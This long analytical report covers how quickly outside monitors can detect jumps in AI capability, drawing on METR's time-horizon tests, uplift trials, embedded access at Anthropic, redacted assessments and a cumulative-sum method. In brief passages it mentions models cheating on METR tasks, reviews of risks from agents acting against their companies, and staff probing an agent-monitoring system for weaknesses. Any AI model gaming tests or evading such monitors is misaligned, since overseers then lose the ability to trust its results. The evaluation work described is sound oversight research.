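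A monitor in a hurry can re-time only the tasks that decide the result. Under the same assumptions, re-timing five 16-hour tasks would take 480 hours of work and cost $48,000, and 20 contractors could finish in about a week once hired. This doesn't require access to the new model, so the monitor can collect the times before any surprising score appears. Refitting the stored runs to the new times then takes a few hours.

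### Harder tasks when the old ones run out

Better data on how long tasks take humans helps little when a model already solves most of the longest tasks. METR reached this point with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations. METR tested an early version during a limited window in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR published the result on 8 May and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

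A monitor could not tell from this whether there had been a jump. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and another month of growth at METR's 131-day doubling time would have brought the frontier to about 14 hours. An estimate of 16 hours or more is close to that, but the interval ran from below Opus 4.6's horizon to more than four times that horizon.

More runs would not have helped much, because there were too few tasks. Even passing all five of the longest tasks would show only, with 95% confidence, that a model would succeed on more than 55% of similar ones. That is barely enough to place its horizon above 16 hours, and it doesn't show how far above. The result also came out five to ten weeks after the test, depending on when in March METR ran it, and the frontier grows by 27–53% in that time.

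The remedy is to write longer tasks. METR wants these to be coherent pieces of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a team could split them up and solve them in parallel. Someone has to write each task and a program to mark it, look for ways to cheat, and have people attempt it.

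The testers then have to run older models on the new tasks to establish a trend to compare the new model with. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that some models were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the testing software, and others had been too far behind the frontier on release to affect the trend. A monitor that expects to need an old model for comparison should test it on new private tasks before the developer withdraws it.

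Writing tasks also takes a lot of money and labor. GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $100,000, and METR's longer tasks took several researcher-years. Models can quickly become too capable for such tasks to measure. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR needed new tasks because the ones used to estimate its original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The enlarged set appeared on 29 January. Opus 4.6 could soon solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and in March Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the set could measure.

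### What METR's November 2026 update added

METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026, 196 days after the notice about the 16-hour limit. At a doubling time of 110 days, the frontier grew about 3.4-fold in that period. Meanwhile, METR had to judge new models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with tests it knew were too short.

Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how they added more open-ended work and tasks that they estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. The longer tasks let METR measure time horizons beyond 16 hours again. Using them, METR found that the time horizon was still growing exponentially, so the growth seen in early 2026 was probably not just an effect of running out of hard tasks.

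The longer scale still has the baseline problem, because at least some of its human times are estimates. Estimating a time is far cheaper than paying several people to work for a week or more, but it makes any one model's horizon less certain.

Work that requires judgement is harder to measure. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. None was clearly useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

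Such tests are slow because no program can mark them, so experts must spend hours on every new model. They also reveal less about partial progress than a time horizon, which can grow from 10 hours to 40. If experts reject all of a model's designs, the result does not show whether the model is close to producing a good one or years away. A real jump in judgement might therefore go unnoticed until models began to pass.

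Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap by giving six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. When staff graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, so a monitor who looked only at the index would have missed this difference. The tasks all came from one organisation, and other employers might rank the models differently.

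### Why tests fall behind, and how far

METR's months with too few long tasks are an example of a general problem, which *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically. The model puts danger on a single scale and assumes that each test can detect a certain level of it. A test for a level above the system's true level detects nothing. A test at or below the true level may detect the ability or miss it, and the tester's estimate is the highest level that any test detects.

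How likely the tester is to notice that a system has crossed a danger threshold depends on how good the tests are between the threshold and the system's true level. Bova and colleagues call this the test sensitivity. If it has a constant value k, then

chance of having detected the crossing = 1 − exp(−k × distance past the threshold)

where exp is the exponential function. At the threshold itself the distance is zero, and so is the chance of detection. As the system moves further past the threshold, more tests can detect it and the chance rises towards 100%.

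With k = 0.5, a system must be about 1.4 units past the danger line before there is a 50% chance that the tester has noticed. That is the distance at which exp(−0.5 × distance) equals one half, or ln 2 ÷ 0.5. With tests four times as sensitive (k = 2), the distance is about 0.35 units.

Bova and colleagues then consider tests that become sparse at high levels. In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5, but the sensitivity drops from 0.5 to 0.1 at level 6, perhaps because there was no money to write harder tests. The table applies their formula to all three cases.

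| Distance past the threshold | Chance of detection, k = 0.5 throughout | k = 2 throughout | k = 0.5 for one unit, then 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 63% | 22% |
| 1 | 39% | 86% | 39% |
| 2 | 63% | 98% | 45% |
| 3 | 78% | over 99% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | over 99% | 59% |

The sparse tests match the steady k = 0.5 tests for the first unit and then almost stop improving. The tester needs nearly 3 units, instead of 1.4, to reach a 50% chance of detection. By the end of the scale, the tester has a 41% chance of having missed the crossing, compared with 8% if the sensitivity had stayed at 0.5. Bova and colleagues find that the chance of missing the threshold rises above 80% if it lies in the part of the scale with few tests.

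The units have no fixed meaning, and nobody has measured k for a real set of tests. For illustration, if one unit were one doubling of the time horizon, 1.4 units would take 152 days at the present doubling time, and 0.35 units would take 38 days. Under these assumptions, a monitor with the weaker tests would need five months to have an even chance of noticing that a model had crossed a threshold, and validation checks would start only after that.

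The model leaves out false alarms, in which a test detects an ability the AI lacks. The cheating in METR's runs shows that these sometimes happen in real tests. Adding more and harder tests would catch more real crossings but also produce more false signals to check. The model also treats danger as a single dimension, although an AI can be far ahead in cybersecurity and ordinary in biology. These simplifications affect the exact percentages more than the main result, which is that a tester with few hard tests will probably notice a crossing late.

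A monitor should therefore build harder tests before they are needed, and aim them at the level the frontier will have reached when the tests are ready. If the frontier time horizon is 40 hours today and the tests take 28 weeks to build, the same as the gap between METR's May notice and its November update, the horizon will be near 140 hours when they are finished. A set of tasks that stops at 60 hours would already be out of date by then.

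But the monitor should not put all its effort into the hardest tasks. Bova and colleagues also tried the reverse case, with weak testing up to level 6 and strong testing above it. The tester had little idea how quickly the systems were approaching the danger line, and was slower to notice when they crossed it. They recommend dividing the money between tests near the current frontier, which show whether a new model has left the trend, and harder tests, which show how far it has gone.

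They also warn that people under a tight deadline may dismiss an early sign of danger as a false positive and then work to justify the dismissal. A slow check makes this easier because it gives everyone a reason to wait. The monitor can reduce the risk by writing down, before a check begins, which result would count as confirmation and a date by which it will decide, even if the check is unfinished.

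### Uplift trials

An uplift trial compares how fast or how well people do a task with and without AI help. The organisers choose the task, recruit participants and decide at random who gets the AI. Such a trial is the most direct way to find out whether a higher test score makes a practical difference.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports one of the best-known trials, which Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took about two hours each and METR paid $150 an hour, or roughly $74,000 in total. The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they actually took 19% longer when they could use it. Models have improved a lot since then, so the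 slowdown is out of date. The trial still shows that neither high test scores nor users' impressions are a safe guide to the effect on real work.

Trials of dangerous abilities are harder to run. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025 they attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some using AI and the rest using only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core series, a difference of one person.

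That result is weak evidence against uplift, because so few people in either group succeeded. A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate to at least about 22%, more than three times the rate in the internet group. The paper came out in February 2026, about eight months after the trial began, and developers had released stronger models by then.

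By early 2026, METR was finding its software trials harder to run, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI for comparison. Some held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving every participant AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

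This design suits a monitor that suspects a jump, because it compares the new model directly with its predecessor. Each participant needs only about one working day. At $150 an hour, participant pay would be $1,200 each, or $48,000 for a trial with 20 people for each of the two models. A monitor with participants already on call could probably finish the trial in two or three weeks.

However, the pilot used a single task, making code run faster, and Opus 4.6 already did unusually well on that kind of work in METR's tests. The 1.8-times speed-up may not carry over to choosing a research question or interpreting a confusing result. METR also labels the work as an unpolished note that has had less review than its research posts. Anyone monitoring research in general would need several tasks, and each would add to the cost.

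The Frontier Model Forum calls trials that simulate a threat extremely resource-intensive and doubts that developers can run one for every model. It suggests running them periodically to estimate the general level of risk, then applying the findings to comparable models. A monitor would then not have to start an eight-month trial after a surprising score. But this works less well for a real jump, because the earlier trials would not have included a model comparable to one far ahead of its predecessors.

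The Forum also points out that a negative trial result may reflect a small sample or an unlucky choice of scenario, and that a positive one may exaggerate the danger because the organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone.

The table lists the four slow checks. The baseline costs use the assumptions above, and the other costs exclude the monitor's own staff salaries unless noted.

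| Check | Calendar time | Cost | Access needed | What it can settle that quick checks cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication by an outside group | One to two weeks or more with access; 119 days for o3, nearly all waiting | About $1,400–32,000 in model charges for 1,000 runs | The model, with its version and settings stated | Whether the score depends on the developer's own set-up |
| New human baselines | About 5 weeks for thirty 16-hour tasks, 12 weeks for thirty 40-hour tasks; a week for five 16-hour tasks | $288,000, $720,000 and $48,000 respectively | The tasks, skilled people and stored results; no access to the model | Whether the long tasks are as hard as the scale assumes |
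| Harder tasks | Many months; 28 weeks between METR's May notice and its November update | Researcher-years, plus the human baselines | The new model and several older ones | How far a model has gone beyond the limit of the old test |
| Uplift trial | Probably two or three weeks for a one-day task with participants on call; five to eight months for the larger trials | About $48,000 in pay for 40 people for a day; $74,000 for METR's 246 programming tasks | Participants and the model; also the older model or a group without AI | Whether the gain helps people do real work |

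## Checks that need access inside the developer

Harder tasks and uplift trials still depend on a model that outsiders can use, and a developer may keep its strongest model to itself. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its own models, which revealed a system called Model 2 that only its staff would use. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5. It was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which is about a month of progress. The gap on the researcher test matters to anyone watching for AI that speeds up AI research, and no test of a public model could have found it.

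### What outsiders cannot find out

Outsiders usually date a model from its launch, but staff may have been using it long before. Outsiders also seldom know how much computing power was used to train it, a figure Anthropic treats as commercially sensitive. Without that figure, a monitor who sees a jump cannot tell whether the company has found better methods that will keep improving its models or has done one unusually large training run, after which later models may return to the old trend.

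Companies publish some figures on how their staff use AI, but these are hard for outsiders to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate what the figure implies for research. If each line of code is as good as it used to be, every economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. Checking the quality of the code would help settle the matter, but that requires access to it.

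To measure how much faster the models are improving, a monitor needs scores from unreleased models, records of the company's computing and staffing over time, and people who can explain the scores and records. Even a reliable figure for researchers' output would not show how much faster the models are improving.

### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is ordinary use of a public model, which allows most of the quick checks. The next level is testing one model before its release. When METR tested GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, it could also examine the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions that METR called an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Such a checklist takes little effort from either side, but the evaluator mostly has to take the answers on trust.

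An outside reviewer may instead read a company's private account of its risks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer with only the report can judge its argument but cannot check the data behind it.

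METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk of AI agents acting against the companies that use them. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models and could see their reasoning. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over its report.

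The deepest access so far lets evaluators work much as employees do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started working this way. That was about a month after the company promised stronger outside assessment in September, but the two organisations had already worked together for a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

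The table orders these levels by how much of the company's information they open up. The times for the middle three are estimates.

| Level of access | What it adds | Time to arrange | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Independent scores for released models | Minutes | Unreleased models, full reasoning, training and usage data |
| Testing before release | A result before launch, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Days with a standing agreement, otherwise weeks | Its other internal models and how it trained this one |
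| Reading the private risk report | The company's own figures, doubts and arguments | Days to weeks once a draft exists | The data behind the report; possibly permission to publish |
| Fixed-term investigation | Internal scores, compute and staffing records, interviews | Weeks to months | Answers to individual requests; evidence from the public version |
| Employee-like access | Internal tools and a continuing view of new models | About a month for METR, after a year of joint work | Some sensitive findings from the public version |

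A higher level of access does not always include the levels below it. During its long investigation at Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models, although it had tested internal models in the spring pilot.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change was due to AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

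METR published its assessment on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most but not all of the team held this view.

The main public evidence is the AECI trend. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A monitor who relied on the narrower interval would be overconfident in the result.

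METR also repeated the calculation with models from all developers and got 1.4. It suggested that the difference may arise because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Whether progress has sped up across developers is a separate dispute, but the lower figure is a reason for caution about Anthropic's own figure.

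Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single step up at Mythos Preview, with the pace otherwise unchanged. That explanation no longer fits when the later, unreleased internal models are included, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also matched it well. So the internal scores are good evidence of more than a single jump, but much weaker evidence that the new rate is exactly double.

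Finding the cause of the acceleration was harder. METR could say confidently from Anthropic's records that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, which no outsider could have established. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

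In informal polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how this speedup and a doubling of progress could both be true, although they sound incompatible.

Models improve because companies use more training compute and researchers find better methods. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier progress, and growth in compute has not changed. For total progress to double, methods must then improve three times as fast, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour.

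Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her labour estimate to about ten times, because new methods get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She says that substantially more or less is plausible, but even this rough calculation shows why a monitor should not treat a poll about people's own working speed as a measure of how fast models improve.

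### How redactions limit a reader's confidence

The redactions removed most of METR's most informative evidence. They covered estimates of progress in methods, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can still examine the AECI trend and dispute the curve, but they cannot check the 80% attributed to AI. They also cannot check a finding highlighted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

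A likelihood ratio shows what a reader loses. Suppose that an evaluator who sees all the evidence reports a jump in 90% of the cases in which there is one and in 9% of those in which there is not. The ratio is 10, and it would raise a prior probability of 30% to 81%. Now suppose the reader cannot see the evidence and thinks there is a 20% chance that the evaluator has misread it so badly that the verdict is no better than a coin toss. The chance of a positive report is then

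- if the jump is real: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%;
- if it is not: 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 50% = 17%.

The ratio falls to 4.8 and the probability to 67%. Even perfectly decisive hidden evidence could not raise the reader's ratio above 9 (90% ÷ 10%), which gives a probability of 79%. To get beyond that, the reader needs evidence they can check directly, or another evaluator who has seen the same material and judged it separately.

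Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on X that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold them, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could shorten the time everyone has to respond. But readers still have to decide how much to trust the result without those details. A government with legal powers could see the evidence without publishing it, and Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

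METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers who know this can at least lower their confidence in the affected findings. If an agreement lets a developer remove evidence without disclosure, even a cautious reader may mistake a partial case for a complete one.

### The August risk report and the warning threshold

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

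The threshold concerns the speed of AI research. The news site SiliconANGLE quotes it as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Cotra sets out the two conditions in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
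- The doubling is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its public report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The company was less confident of this than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further gains. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

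METR's argument is stronger. Measurements with a plausible range of about 1.1 to 2.9 can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public statement that the threshold had not been met sounded much firmer than the evidence behind it. A monitor who saw the private wording would have learned that the odds of the threshold having been met were close to even.

Still, METR did not find that the models had definitely crossed the policy's threshold. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of past progress, whereas METR's twofold estimate in the November assessment uses the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of that period, so comparing with its fastest earlier stretch could give a lower figure. Also, if progress has doubled but AI supplied only 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one. A strict reader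 could say this falls short, although the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly due to AI.

By early November Anthropic had moved closer to METR's position, writing in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

### How late the reviews came

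The August report covered the period up to 15 July and came out 30 days later, on 14 August (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR's review of the section on automated research came out 83 days after that. In all, 113 days passed between the date when METR thought the models might have crossed the threshold and the day it could say so publicly. At a doubling time of 110 days, the frontier slightly more than doubled in that period.

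Earlier reviews were quicker. The table dates the February risk report to 24 February because Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives that day as the start of the period the August report covers. The last column uses the 110-day doubling time in every row.

| Anthropic document | Date | METR's review | Lag | Frontier growth during the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February | 12 March | 29 days | 20% |
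| February risk report, automated research | 24 February | 8 May | 73 days | 58% |
| August risk report, misalignment | 14 August | 20 October | 67 days | 53% |
| August risk report, automated research | 14 August | 5 November | 83 days | 69% |

The May review shows that some of this time went into useful work. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of Opus 4.6 or any weaker model automating research was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. It also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility METR later investigated at Anthropic.

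METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the February evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what it learned later, including from its own tests and from the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Waiting therefore served as a check, but when the review appeared, its reassurance about Opus 4.6 no longer covered Anthropic's strongest known model. METR published its time horizon for the more capable Mythos Preview the same day.

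### Access agreed in advance

Most of these delays would be shorter if the evaluator already had access when a question arose. If METR had worked on the August report while Anthropic was writing it and published its review on the same day, the review would have come 30 days after the coverage date instead of 113, and the frontier would have grown by 21% in that time instead of 104%. This is the largest possible reduction, because METR's wider investigation had started only two days before the report came out, and part of the 83 days between the report and the review went into analysis that METR would have had to do anyway.

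Repeated assessments should save time too. The autumn investigation took 78 days, long enough for the frontier to grow by 63%. A team that already knows which records exist and whom to ask could perhaps update the main estimate in three weeks, during which the frontier would grow by 14%. METR has completed other internal work in that time. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research.

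An agreement also has to state what triggers a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. A fixed trigger, such as a set number of days after most staff gain access to a new model, would start a review without anyone having to request it.

Standing access makes it harder for evaluators to remain independent, because an evaluator that has built its work around one company's data has more to lose from a dispute than one that visits once. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, but other ties can develop. One member of METR's autumn team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague who did not have the conflict review that person's work.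 METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The company also controls which questions the evaluators can pursue. During the autumn investigation, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. A written list of data that the evaluator will always receive would make it harder to drop a check this way, or at least make the decision more visible.

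Confidential information is also at risk once outsiders hold it. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key in March and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit for running public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's equipment, because the most sensitive files need not leave the company. However, this also makes them more dependent on the developer to do their work.

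Checks inside a developer also take up scarce staff. If all six METR employees worked at Anthropic full time for a year, they would use about eleven times as much labour as the autumn investigation and cover only one developer. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out when the arrangement became public that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

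The disclosure terms of an access agreement are probably the most valuable ones for a monitor that aims for speed. An embedded team may learn of a jump within days and still be unable to tell anyone outside the company. The agreement should name the government officials the team may inform at once, and give the developer a short deadline for requesting redactions from a public statement. It should also guarantee, as METR's did, that the evaluator can publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say which depend on evidence that readers cannot see.

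## Telling whether AI progress as a whole has sped up

METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much faster that one company was improving its models. Someone checking whether AI progress in general has sped up can use public scores, but has to wait for more of them, because one high score may come from a single model that leapt ahead before the frontier went back to its old pace. A faster pace shows only when several later models move further and further above the old trend.

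The ECI gives an idea of how long that takes. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since their release, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. One month after a change of that size, the best score is only two-thirds of a point above the old trend. The 90% interval for a single recent frontier model's score extends about 3 points in each direction, so the gap takes four or five months to become as large as that uncertainty.

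More model releases do not always provide more evidence about the pace of progress. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, which scored 161, 159 and 156, and the two lower scores add little to the highest. The same problem applies to unreleased models. Two of the internal Anthropic models in METR's assessment have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay infers that each pair came from the same underlying training run.

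### The cumulative sum method

Statisticians detect changes of this kind with the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM. It works like Wald's test, except that it resets to zero and continues when Wald's test would accept the old rate and stop.

1. Choose a reading to take at regular intervals, such as the rise in the best ECI score each quarter.
2. Write down the old rate, the faster rate worth detecting, and how much the readings usually scatter.
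3. Give each reading a score, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The score is positive if the reading fits the faster rate better and negative if it fits the old rate better.
4. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero, so that years of slow progress cannot hide a later change.
5. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a boundary fixed in advance. If the boundary is the natural logarithm of 100, false alarms will come at least 100 readings apart on average.

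The 2024 change can serve as an example. The old rate of 6 points a year is 1.5 a quarter, and the new rate of 14 is 3.5. Assume that quarterly gains scatter around either rate with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 2 points. The score for each quarter is then the difference between the rates, divided by the square of the standard deviation and multiplied by the distance of the gain from the midpoint:

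score = (2 ÷ 4) × (gain − 2.5)

| Quarter | Best ECI score at the end | Gain | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 126.51 | 0.32 | 0 |
| April–June 2024 | 130.00 | 3.49 | 0.50 |
| July–September 2024 | 136.64 | 6.64 | 2.57 |
| October–December 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 4.33 |
| January–March 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 4.06 |
| April–June 2025 | 147.51 | 2.88 | 4.25 |
| July–September 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
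| October–December 2025 | 155.07 | 5.07 | 5.53 |

A monitor who accepted one false alarm every 20 quarters would have set the boundary at ln 20, or 3.0, and raised the alarm at the end of 2024. If the monitor accepted only one every 100 quarters, the boundary would have been 4.6 and the alarm would have come a year later.

Nobody could have run exactly this calculation at the time, because it uses scores Epoch AI had calculated by September 2026 and takes both rates from lines fitted to the same models. Most of the total in the table came from two quarters, in which OpenAI released o1-mini and o1. Over the next three quarters the frontier gained about 10 points a year, roughly halfway between the old rate and the new one. The early alarm would have correctly signalled a change, but for most of 2025 a monitor using this method could not have told whether it was a lasting increase in pace or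 a single large step.

A simple formula gives the usual delay between a change and the alarm:

delay ≈ ln(readings between false alarms) ÷ information per reading

The information per reading is the average amount that each reading after the change adds to the running total. If the readings are normally distributed, it equals half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 and a shift of two gives 2.

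| Shift in the readings | False alarms accepted | Delay in readings | Delay if each reading takes a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | one per 100 readings | 4.6 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 9 | 2 years 4 months |
| 1 standard deviation | one per 20 readings | 3.0 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 6 | 18 months |
| 2 standard deviations | one per 100 readings | 4.6 ÷ 2 ≈ 2 | 7 months |

The formula is only approximate for so few readings and probably overstates the delay. A boundary of 4.6 produces false alarms several times less often than once in 100 readings, so a monitor who would accept one per 100 could lower it. With the lower boundary, a more exact calculation gives a delay of about 6 readings instead of 9.

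Accepting five times as many false alarms shortens the delay by a third, while a shift twice as large shortens it by three-quarters. A monitor can't make the shift larger, but halving the scatter has the same effect, so better measurements shorten the delay more than accepting more false alarms does. Taking readings more often doesn't help by itself. A monthly gain is a third as large as a quarterly one but has more than half the scatter, so three monthly readings together contain about as much information as one quarterly reading.

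From January 2025 to June 2026, the quarterly gains in the best ECI score averaged 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the quarterly average would shift by about three standard deviations, and a monitor using this method would probably notice within a quarter or two. An increase of a third would shift it by only one standard deviation, which takes more than two years to detect with the strict boundary. These delays are rough because six quarters are too few to estimate the standard deviation well.

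### How long the 2024 change took to confirm

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, the most thorough test of the 2024 change, came out on 16 April 2026, 19 months after the first reasoning models. At METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023, the time horizon grew more than twentyfold over those 19 months.

Epoch AI examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. The analysts fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Those in between included an exponential, a line with one bend, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

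A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it used an expanding-window test. It fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024, measured how far each curve missed the scores from the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process until the data ran out. The broad conclusions were the same across four ways of preparing the data, which included counting only record-setting models and counting only the main releases from three large developers.

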